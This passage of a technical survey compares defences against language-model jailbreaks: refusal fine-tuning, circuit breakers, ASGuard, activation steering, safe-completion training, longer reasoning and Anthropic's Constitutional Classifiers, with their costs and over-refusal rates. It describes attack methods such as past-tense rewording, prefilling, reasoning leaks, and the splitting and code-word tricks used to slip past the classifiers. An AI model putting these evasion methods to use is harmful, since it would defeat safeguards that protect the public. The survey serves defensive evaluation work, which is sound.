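- How does the ASR change between 1, 10 and 100 attempts per goal, and did the testers vary the wording?
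- What is the ASR on the same model without the defence, both under attack and for plain requests with the same number of attempts? *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates unsafe answers to unmodified requests from the further decline that an attack causes.
- How often does the judge miss successes and raise false alarms, on the defended and the undefended model separately?
- Did the tests include conversations? Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the security vendor Cisco, ranked closed models differently when attacks ran over several messages.
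- What did the cheapest successful attack cost, and can other people reuse it?
- Do the ASR and the utility loss come from the same operating point? A filter can be strict in the security test and lenient in the helpfulness test.

Luo and Han answer several of these questions for their security stack, but not the ones about conversations and about attackers who know the defence. Nasr and colleagues recommend human testers who have full details of the defence. Before dedicating 86 GB of memory to Luo and Han's stack, a provider should pay a few skilled people to attack it for a week.

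## Changing the model through retraining, steering and safe completions

A company that has a model's weights can retrain the model or alter its activations, as well as putting prompts and filters around it. Changes inside the model usually add little or nothing to response time or memory use, unlike a stack of guard models. The company instead spends money earlier, on training data, computing and testing. A change to the weights can affect every answer, whereas a filter affects only the answers it blocks, so the company has to retest the model on everything its users do. It also has to repeat the work when it moves to a new base model.

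| Method | What it changes | Access needed | Main cost | Adjustable after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal fine-tuning | The weights, using examples of refusals | Weights | Training and retesting | Only by retraining |
| Circuit breakers | The weights, so that harmful text disrupts the model's internal states | Weights | Training and retesting | Only by retraining |
| ASGuard | The weights, after a search for the parts that one attack exploits | Weights | The search, training and retesting | Only by retraining |
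| Activation steering | The activations, during each answer | Activations | Finding a direction and testing its strength | Yes |
| Safe-completion training | The weights, using rewards for safe and helpful answers | Weights and two automatic graders | Reinforcement learning | Only by retraining |
| Extra reasoning | How long the model reasons before it answers | Often just a setting | Delay on every answer | Yes |

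### Refusal fine-tuning and its training mix

The simplest form of retraining shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals. Developers add ordinary conversations so that the model doesn't start refusing everything or forget what it knew. If a share w of the examples are refusals, the training minimises

L = w × L(refusals) + (1 − w) × L(ordinary chat)

where each L on the right is the model's average error in predicting the desired answers. Raising w generally makes the model refuse more, so the mix sets an operating point much as a threshold does for a filter. But a provider can move a threshold in seconds, and each new mix needs another training run.

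*ASGUARD* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) compared two training-data mixes as defences against past-tense jailbreaks, which ask, for example, how people made a Molotov cocktail instead of how to make one. Refusals of such requests made up 5% of one mix and 30% of the other. The table also gives refusals of safe prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset and scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

| Model and share of refusals | Past-tense ASR | Hard safe prompts refused | MMLU |
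|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no retraining | 42% | 28.9% | 68.2 |
| 5% | 21% | 50.8% | 67.8 |
| 30% | 3% | 80.3% | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no retraining | 51% | 12.9% | 74.2 |
| 5% | 47% | 38.8% | 74.3 |
| 30% | 0% | 98.5% | 74.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, no retraining | 38% | 70.5% | 72.2 |
| 5% | 0% | 89.0% | 43.1 |
| 30% | 0% | 94.9% | 65.1 |

A mix that works on one model can be a poor choice for another. With 5% refusals, Llama's attack success rate (ASR) halved, but Qwen became three times as likely to refuse a hard safe prompt and gained almost no protection. Gemma's ASR fell to zero with the same mix, perhaps because its training set had 5,000 examples instead of 1,000 and so contained five times as many refusals. A provider would have to train several versions and test each one. It also couldn't rely on the exam, because Qwen's MMLU score hardly moved while the model came to refuse nearly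 every hard safe prompt. (Figures from the hard subset overstate how often ordinary users would meet a refusal.)

Training on examples from a single attack can also make a model less likely to refuse other harmful requests. Park and colleagues repeated the 30% mix on Llama with GCG suffixes, and then with LogiBreak, which rewrites requests as formal logic. The ASR fell from 15% to 2% for GCG and from 30% to 0% for LogiBreak. But refusals of plain toxic prompts also fell, from 88.5% to 66.1% after the GCG training and to 59.3% after the LogiBreak training. Refusals of hard safe prompts dropped to about 2%. The training probably taught the model to treat strange formatting as a sign of a harmful request. A developer could counter this by also training on refusals of plain harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless requests in the strange format.

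### Circuit breakers

Refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the answer, such as "Here is how to", and the model often continues from there. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead trained models so that their internal states break down when they produce harmful text, whatever the prompt.

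1. The developer collects harmful answers in one set and ordinary conversations in another. For a model that already refuses well, the first set leaves out the harmful requests, because they would trigger a refusal before the harmful states appeared.
2. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model and trains a small add-on to a second copy.
3. On harmful text, the training pushes the second copy's activations away from those of the frozen copy. On ordinary text, it keeps them close.

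With a for the frozen copy's activations and b for the new ones, the two penalties are

L(harmful) = max(0, cosine similarity of a and b)

L(ordinary) = distance between a and b

A cosine similarity of 1 means the old and new activations point the same way. The harmful penalty falls to zero once the similarity reaches 0, which means they are unrelated. At step t of T, the weights on the harmful and ordinary penalties are proportional to 1 − t/2T and t/2T, respectively, so training starts with only the harmful penalty and ends with equal weight on both.

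A model with circuit breakers may produce incoherent text instead of a refusal. This would confuse a user who triggered them by accident, but a provider could monitor the model's activations to detect when this happens and show a proper message.

| Model | Average ASR | Prefilling ASR | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | Over-refusal on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.1% | 84.9% | 8.05 | 2.2% |
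| With circuit breakers | 3.8% | 3.3% | 8.00 | 6.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 95.0% | 7.60 | 2.0% |
| With circuit breakers | 9.8% | 4.9% | 7.53 | 3.4% |

MT-Bench rates answers to ordinary instructions, and WildChat contains real conversations. Llama's MT-Bench score barely changed while its over-refusal nearly tripled, so a provider would need both measures to see the defence's side effects. XSTest would not help measure over-refusal here, because Zou and colleagues included its prompts in the ordinary text used for training.

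The trained model needs no extra computing when it answers. On Llama, a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the activations and stops harmful answers, came fairly close to the trained model's protection at the same over-refusal rate. Across five types of test, the average attack success rate was 6.8% with the probe and 3.1% with the trained model.

Later tests were much less favourable. In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran ten attacks on the Llama model with circuit breakers and measured an ASR of 23.0%, compared with 31.1% for the original model. This was a reduction of about a quarter, compared with 90% in the first study. Nasr and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to circuit breakers and reached an ASR of 100%. The method may still stop many copied prompts, but the original figures don't show how well it performs against an attacker who keeps trying.

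### Repairing one weakness with ASGuard

Park and colleagues designed ASGuard to change only the attention heads that a particular attack exploits. Attention heads are the model components that carry information from one position in the text to another.

1. **Find the heads.** For each of 100 harmful requests, a program writes 20 past-tense versions. A tracing method then compares cases where the change of tense works with cases where the model refuses both versions, and picks out the heads that matter only in the successful attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B there were 11. Switching them off cut the ASR from 42% to 29%.
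2. **Scale their output.** With the model's weights frozen, training finds a multiplier for each number that these heads produce, so as to make refusals more likely. If a head produces (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and its multipliers are (0.1, 1.0, 1.4), the model receives (0.2, −1.0, 0.7). This step alone brought the ASR down to 13% but lowered the MMLU score from 68.2 to 64.3.
3. **Retrain, then remove the multipliers.** The developer fine-tunes the weights on refusals with the multipliers in place. Since the usual route through the vulnerable heads is disturbed, the training has to build refusal on other parts of the model. The finished model has no multipliers and runs at its normal speed.

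The comparison on Llama-3.1-8B looks like a clear win for ASGuard:

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Past-tense ASR | Toxic prompts refused | Hard safe prompts refused | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 88.5% | 28.9% | 66.7 |
| Fine-tuned, 5% refusals | 21% | 94.1% | 50.8% | 72.4 |
| Fine-tuned, 30% refusals | 3% | 91.9% | 80.3% | 52.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 85.1% | 84.8% | 30.6 |
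| ASGuard | 8% | 96.4% | 66.8% | 71.8 |

ASGuard cut the ASR by 34 points and scored 71.8 for robustness. Circuit breakers stopped every attack but scored only 30.6, which Park and colleagues put down to over-refusal. Their robustness score averages three terms. Writing T for the percentage of toxic prompts refused, H for the percentage of hard safe prompts refused and M for the MMLU score, with a zero marking the original model's values,

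R = ⅓ × [ (T − T₀)/(100 − T₀) + 1 − (H − H₀)/(100 − H₀) + 1 − |M − M₀|/M₀ ]

and the published figure is R × 100. ASGuard's three terms are 0.69, 0.47 and 1.00, and those for circuit breakers are −0.30, 0.21 and 1.00.

By this formula, an unchanged model scores 66.7, only about five points below ASGuard's 71.8. A model that refused every prompt in both OR-Bench sets would also score 66.7 if its exam results stayed the same. If it also stopped every attack, its overall score, which the study calculates by averaging R with the fall in ASR, would be 54.3, higher than ASGuard's 52.9. Similarly, on Qwen, the version that refused 98.5% of hard safe prompts scored 58.7 overall, almost the same as ASGuard's 58.8.

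The score also gives toxic prompts far more weight than over-refusal. The original Llama already refused 88.5% of toxic prompts, which leaves little room for improvement, so one percentage point of change in that rate counts about six times as much as one point of over-refusal. Toxic prompts account for about 33 of the 41 points between ASGuard and circuit breakers, but over-refusal explains most of the gap between circuit breakers and the original model.

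A provider should ignore the combined score and look at the separate columns. ASGuard more than doubled Llama's refusals of hard safe prompts and raised Qwen's from 12.9% to 70.5%. Few providers of general assistants could accept that to close one loophole. Still, the method seems to help compared with plain fine-tuning. If over-refusal rose in a straight line between the two mixes, a mix with ASGuard's ASR of 8% would refuse about 72% of hard safe prompts on Llama and 88% on Qwen, compared with 67% and 71% for ASGuard. The difference on Llama is small enough that a well-chosen mix might match ASGuard.

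As a control, Park and colleagues ran the same procedure on ten random heads. The ASR fell to 5%, lower than with the heads found by the search, but the model refused 89.0% of hard safe prompts. This suggests that the fine-tuning would have stopped most of the attacks without the search, and that the search limited over-refusal.

Training and testing also used the same 100 requests, so the past-tense results partly measure how well the model learned those requests. Tests with other attacks are more informative. Training the Llama model only on past-tense prompts reduced the attack success rate of GCG from 15% to 1% and that of LogiBreak from 30% to 15%.

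The result for circuit breakers may reflect the settings used as much as the method itself. On Qwen, they lowered the past-tense ASR only from 51% to 47%, and over-refusal stayed at 13%. Since the same technique was far too strong on one model and had almost no effect on another, a provider would want to try settings in between.

### Steering the model as it writes

Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations during each answer, without changing its weights. In Jailbreak Antidote (Shen et al., 2024), the provider first records the activations at the last word fragment of many harmful and harmless prompts. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these activations vary most. This calculation doesn't use the labels "harmful" and "harmless", so it finds a safety direction only if harmfulness is the main difference between the prompts.

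The provider then sets two controls. The strength α determines how far to push the activations, and the share k determines how many of the direction's dimensions to use, starting with the largest. With h for the activations, d for the direction and m for a list that has 1 for each dimension kept and 0 for the rest,

h′ = h + α × (d ⊙ m)

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Suppose h is (1.0, 0.5, −0.2, 0.3) and d is (0.7, 0.1, −0.7, 0.1). Keeping half of the dimensions leaves (0.7, 0, −0.7, 0). With a strength of 2, the new activations are (2.4, 0.5, −1.6, 0.3). Real models have thousands of dimensions, and Shen and colleagues found that changing about 5% of them gave most of the safety benefit with little loss of helpfulness. With 0.5% there was hardly any benefit, and with all of them the win rate dropped sharply.

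The win rates below compare each defended model with its own undefended version, so 50% means no change.

| Model (2024 results) | ASR without defence | ASR with Jailbreak Antidote | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 31.1% | 0.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9% | 22.0% | 51.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 45.5% | 21.9% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 38.6% | 0.0% | 53.5% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 37.3% | 6.1% | 52.8% |

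Steering answered faster than any other defence in the study, and most of the others lowered the win rate much more. On Llama-3.1-8B, Self-Reminder had an ASR of 31.4% and a win rate of 41.2%. A variant of SmoothLLM that rewords the prompt had a lower ASR than steering, at 13.4%, but its win rate was 26.6%.

The result differed greatly between two successive versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so a provider can't assume it will carry over to its own model. A win rate of 52% also doesn't rule out over-refusal, and the ten attacks were not adapted to the defence.

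There is some doubt about whether one direction can separate harmful from harmless requests at all. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, examined more than 30,000 prompts on Vicuna-7B. In samples of about 100 prompts of each kind, a straight line separated the two groups. In samples of thousands, the groups overlapped in most of the model's layers. Their own defence therefore doesn't push in one direction but pulls unusually large or small activations back towards the average:

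x′ = α × tanh(β × (x − μ)) + μ

Here x is one activation, μ is the average for that layer, and α and β are settings that determine how far x can be from μ. With suitable settings, values near the average hardly change, while extreme values are kept within α of it. Gao and colleagues report that this stopped over 98% of attacks and reduced general ability by less than 2%. Models newer than Vicuna may behave differently.

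Steering also affects behaviour that the provider didn't intend to change. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three open-weight models. Side effects were common and often one-way, so steering behaviour A could change B without the reverse being true. Their size depended mainly on which behaviour was being steered. Ong and colleagues could usually use the unsteered model's activations to predict whether a side effect would be an increase or a decrease, which would let a provider decide what to test before switching the steering on.

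Steering a model for a purpose other than safety can make it less safe. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks while accuracy on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, typically changed by less than 5%. A company that steers its chatbot towards a friendlier tone should therefore rerun its jailbreak tests, even if the chatbot's scores on such benchmarks have barely changed.

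Because the steering strength is a number, a provider can raise it during an attack or lower it for trusted users without retraining. Anyone else who gains control of it can lower it to weaken the defence. Shen and colleagues found that a negative strength made models less safe than no steering did. Retrained weights have no such setting, but anyone who holds a copy of them can train the refusals away.

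### Safe completions

Developers can train a model to give the most helpful answer that its safety policy allows, instead of only complying or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way to better handle dual-use requests, which can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full figures when the researchers posed an engineering problem about the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but it refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly.

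The training has two stages. First, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and two graders score each one from 0 to 1, for helpfulness h and safety s. The reward is

r = h × s

A useful refusal can also earn a high helpfulness grade. The grades below are invented examples for a question about how thieves steal cars. OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of car theft methods but not instructions.

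| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Broad overview of known methods | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Yuan and colleagues describe the policy as a strict limit, but an answer with a mild violation can score higher than a fully safe one if it is helpful enough. With a safety grade of 0.6, the same answer would score 0.54, below the broad overview. The operating point therefore depends heavily on how harshly the safety grader marks small violations.

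OpenAI tested the method on a controlled pair of models that differed only in their safety training, and on o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Three to five outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity.

| Pair | Safe answers, refusal training | Safe answers, safe completions | Refusal-trained model more helpful | Safe-completion model more helpful |
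|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, safety was about the same and helpfulness improved a good deal, which is an unusually good result. Results were similar when automatic graders scored responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The controlled pair improved on dual-use prompts but not on malicious ones overall, so other differences between o3 and GPT-5 probably explain part of GPT-5 Thinking's larger gains.

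Some of the added helpfulness is modest. On the automatic graders' four-point scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2. In the controlled pair, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point, which can happen when a model explains its refusals without giving users what they asked for. An explained refusal is still better than a bare one for an innocent user whom the model has misread.

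The unsafe answers also became less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. This improvement would not appear in an ASR that counts every unsafe answer equally.

OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, using a sample of user prompts on sensitive subjects rather than jailbreaks that someone kept refining. Luo and Han independently tested GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller, later model in the GPT-5 series. Without added defences, it refused no safe XSTest questions, but one jailbreak still worked for 74% of goals. If it had the same kind of training, safe completions largely avoid over-refusal but don't remove the need for filters.

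Few deployers could run this training, since it takes reinforcement learning, a detailed written policy and two reliable graders. Most will instead choose a model whose developer has already done it. A company with access to the model's activations may have a cheaper option. *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses steering to add explanations and safe alternatives to refusals without changing the model's decision to refuse.

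### Longer reasoning as a defence

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they can use some of those steps to work out the purpose of a suspicious request. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer and measured how often attacks succeeded. Longer reasoning helped against a variety of attacks, and in many cases the success rate approached zero, even though the models had no special training against those attacks. In some important cases, it didn't help. Many hosted services let customers choose how much a model reasons, so this defence doesn't always require access to the weights.

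Longer reasoning delays every request by the number of extra reasoning tokens divided by the model's writing speed. At 80 tokens per second, 2,000 extra tokens add 25 seconds, and an agent incurs that delay at every call. Luo and Han's utility stack added only about half a second. Longer reasoning makes the most sense as a defence when the provider already wants it for better answers.

Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made the open models DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Phi-reasoning more robust. When the attacker could read the reasoning, however, longer reasoning consistently made them less robust. A model may write down harmful details while it considers a request and then refuse in its final answer. The longer it reasons, the more chances it has to leak such details.

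A provider that relies on this defence should therefore hide the reasoning from users. However, Wu and Xiang warn that some attacks extract hidden reasoning, and that models that call tools while they reason remain vulnerable.

Longer reasoning also adds less robustness to a model that is easy to break than to one that is already robust, according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025). The paper's explanation is that reasoning helps a model follow its safety instructions only when the attack resembles something in its training data. Weaker models did benefit when the researchers limited how far an attack could alter the input. A company with a poorly protected open model should probably spend on safety training or a filter before it pays for longer reasoning.

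A developer can reduce the average delay by using long reasoning only for requests that a lightweight filter flags. If the filter flags 5% of traffic, the average falls from 25 seconds to 1.25. Flagged requests still take the full 25 seconds, and attacks that get past the filter also avoid the long reasoning.

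## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the cost of filtering a hosted model

A cheap check that decides which requests need an expensive safeguard can save money on filters as well as on long reasoning. Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on servers it controls, has published the costs of one filtering system before and after adding such a check. In January 2025, the filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A year later, with the check in place, they added about 1%, and paid attackers found fewer serious weaknesses per attempt.

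### Training filters from written rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks, because an untrained person needs correct and detailed answers at every stage of a long process and cannot check them. A simple model in the paper shows why partial protection might be enough. Each step of the process succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. An attacker who faces the filters gets full detail for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest, so the chance of success per step is

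0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

A ten-step process then succeeds 7% of the time, compared with 60% for an unguarded model. Attackers can ask again after a failed step, so the defence probably helps less than these figures suggest.

The filters learn from a "constitution", a list in plain English of forbidden and permitted content. The chemical-weapons version forbids help with making or obtaining the most tightly controlled chemicals, and permits school chemistry, food preservation and the chemistry of fireworks. It also permits fake IDs and counterfeit money, because Anthropic relies on Claude's safety training to refuse those requests.

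The rules become training data in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, and answers to them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Programs translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The developers add harmless requests collected from contractors and fine-tune the classifiers on the whole set.

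Examples from the permitted list improved robustness by over 40%. They probably helped the classifiers learn where the boundary lies, which allowed stricter thresholds without more false alarms. When the boundary is wrong, the developers can edit the rules and retrain, as Anthropic did in August 2026 for the biology filters on its Claude Fable 5 model. This took several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* (2026).

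Filters with a narrow scope cause fewer refusals, because each extra subject brings its own borderline questions. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the wider set of weapons, the filters refused about 1.74% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The chemical-weapons filters added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals, though the two figures aren't measured in quite the same way.

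### Stopping an answer partway through

The first system had an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier read the whole prompt and blocked forbidden requests. It also blocked attempts to teach Claude a cipher, since the output classifier might miss forbidden content in an answer written in one.

The output classifier read only the answer. After each token it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the service stopped at the first token t where

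P(complete answer is harmful | tokens 1 to t) > threshold

Unlike an ordinary output guard, a streaming classifier lets the service show text as the model writes it, but the user keeps whatever appeared before the cut-off. To measure how often this exposes harmful material, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts and cut each blocked answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. Harmful material remained in 117 of the shortened answers, or 1.17% of all attempts.

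During training, the score for each position gradually shifted from the classifier's estimate at that position to its highest estimate so far. The highest estimate matches how the service uses the classifier, because one high score ends the answer and later low scores can't restart it.

### What the first version achieved

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems, and it is easy to credit one with the other's results.

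| | Prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Model used for the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Attackers | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | Automated jailbreak prompts |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | ASR cut from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic | 0.38 points more than without filters |
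| Overhead | Not given | 23.7% |

The prototype withstood thousands of hours of skilled attack, but it refused 44% of traffic, which is too much for any company to sell as a service. The improved version was practical enough to sell, but its attack success rate (ASR) was measured on prompts assembled by a program, some of them designed to get past classifiers.

On a sample of the prototype participants' own prompts, Claude's safety training alone allowed an ASR of 14%, so the 86% doesn't measure Claude's general weakness either. The input classifier reduced the 14% to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. The 14% was low probably because participants had reworded the questions so much that the answers no longer contained what the graders were looking for.

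In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack its chemical-weapons filters in a demonstration. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Attacks were easier because participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. Still, the result is a better guide to how well such filters resist attack than the prototype's perfect record.

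The 0.38-point rise in refusals amounts to 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant. The effect on chemistry questions was much larger. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of ordinary users' chemistry questions, on top of the 3.6% that Claude already refused. They also blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science problems, compared with 1.5% of those in the easier MMLU exam. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes. An average over all users is therefore a poor estimate of how often a laboratory or chemistry department would have its questions blocked.

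Sharma and colleagues estimated the overhead from Anthropic's own prices per token. In a sample of real traffic, the average input had 19,323 tokens and the average answer had 607. The input classifier reads the input and the output classifier reads the answer, so about 97% of the tokens they read came from prompts, which the model also has to read. The percentage overhead would probably be lower on a service with short prompts and long answers, because reading an answer costs less than writing it.

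### Reading the prompt and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited a gap between the input and output classifiers. Some scattered the pieces of a forbidden request through a long, harmless text and told Claude to reassemble them. Others had Claude use innocent code words in its answer, such as "food flavourings" for chemical ingredients. The input contained no obvious request for the first classifier to detect, and the output appeared to the second to be only about flavourings.

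These disguises also make the answers worse. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the hardest GPQA questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, respectively. The gap is worrying because it suggests that an attacker could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks each batch of the answer in the context of the prompt as Claude writes. The server stores the classifier's calculations for the prompt, so the classifier doesn't reprocess it for each batch. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing than the old pair because a larger model now checked the answers.

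### The arithmetic of a two-stage filter

To reduce this cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper check in front. If the first stage costs c₁ as a share of the main model's inference cost, the second stage costs c₂, and the first stage passes on a share p of traffic, then

overhead = c₁ + p × c₂

If the first stage adds 1% overhead to all traffic and passes 5% of it to a second stage that adds 25%, the total overhead is 1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.25%. Sending everything to the second stage would add 25%. The saving shrinks as the first stage passes on more traffic. At a chemical supplier's help desk, it might pass on 40% of questions, which would raise the overhead to 11%.

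The first stage can often flag harmless exchanges without annoying users, because it passes suspicious exchanges to the next stage instead of refusing them. In Anthropic's final system, the first stage passed on about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of flagged exchanges were not refused.

Attacks that the first stage misses never reach the second, as with long reasoning reserved for flagged requests. If the first stage catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the whole system catches about 93%. The developers therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks.

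In the first two-stage version, both stages were separate language models. The smaller one cost about a third as much as the larger and passed on about 10% of traffic. The first stage's share of the total cost was therefore

1 ÷ (1 + 0.1 × 3) = 77%

which is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. A better second stage could save little more, so they looked for a cheaper first stage.

### Using the model's own activations

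Claude's activations already contain information about whether an exchange is harmful. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ is the list of activations from every layer of the model at token t, and w and b are learned in training. A high zₜ means the exchange looks harmful at that point. For a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

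Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with a harmless introduction, and a naive training method would teach the probe to treat such introductions as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes:

- **Averaging.** They averaged the score over 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one stray word scores +10, the average is about −3.1, so the word doesn't stop the answer. The live system uses a running average that needs less memory.
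- **Weighting.** They gave each position a weight in the training error proportional to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. Positions that look harmless then hardly count, so the probe can treat a harmless introduction as harmless. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm counts heavily, as it should, because it would cut off a real user.

On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, the probe came close to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, with an ASR of about 1.4%. It did raise more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes, much as Luo and Han found that differently built guards miss different attacks. The final system therefore combines them. The probe monitors every exchange, and when its score is high enough, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too:

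final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

### How much cheaper, and how much safer?

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Traffic refused |
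|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in compute is too large for differences in measurement to explain. If the old pair of classifiers added 23.7% to inference compute, as in the first paper, a system using 3.5% as much would add 0.8%, close to the 1% that Anthropic gives in its summary for traffic on Claude Opus 4. The new design accounts for only part of the fall, because newer models and better engineering alone cut the larger classifier's compute to about a third.

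The gain in safety is less certain. Vulnerabilities per query fell by nearly three quarters between the first and last systems, but the last figure is based on a single discovery. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the last one would have at most one of the 14 discoveries about 15% of the time by chance. The tests also changed. For the last two systems, participants got free access and practice questions with marking schemes, which should have helped the attackers. Half of the forbidden questions were new, and the protected Claude model was different. The data therefore don't prove that the last system is stronger, though they give no sign that it is weaker.

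These rates can't be compared with the 4.4% from the first paper, because that is the share of finished jailbreak prompts that worked, while most of the 198,000 queries were steps in developing an attack. The results also don't rule out a universal jailbreak. No participant found one for the last system in over 1,700 hours, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two language models, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

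Anthropic's summary says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The first figure is an increase over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the second is the share of all traffic that the new system would refuse, including any requests that deserved it. Measured in the same way, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third. The version with two language models refused slightly less, at 0.036%. Anthropic thus accepted about 140 more refusals per million requests for a system that costs an eighth as much, which seems a good bargain. (A conference abstract for *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a refusal rate of 0.036% and a 5.4-fold saving, because it describes that earlier version.)

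### Weaknesses and later additions

Government testers in the United States and Britain found universal jailbreaks against several versions of the classifiers. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic said it had responded by patching some weaknesses and restructuring its safeguards to deal with a whole class of attack. In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute announced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

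A provider should test its whole service, because a test of the classifier alone would not reveal either of two faults that Anthropic has had. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an Anthropic review which found that the company's biological filters had not covered conversations with contractors. Anthropic used another Claude model to search the transcripts, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate attack exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse. The other fault occurred earlier, during the bounty programme for the prototype, when a programming error let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had raised an alarm.

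In October 2026 Anthropic described another layer that adds little compute, which it had been running since June. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain that the system adds a short instruction after each answer, and Claude then writes a brief safety assessment of the conversation. The server has already processed the conversation, so it avoids the second round of processing that made up most of the first classifiers' added compute. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports an overhead of under 2%.

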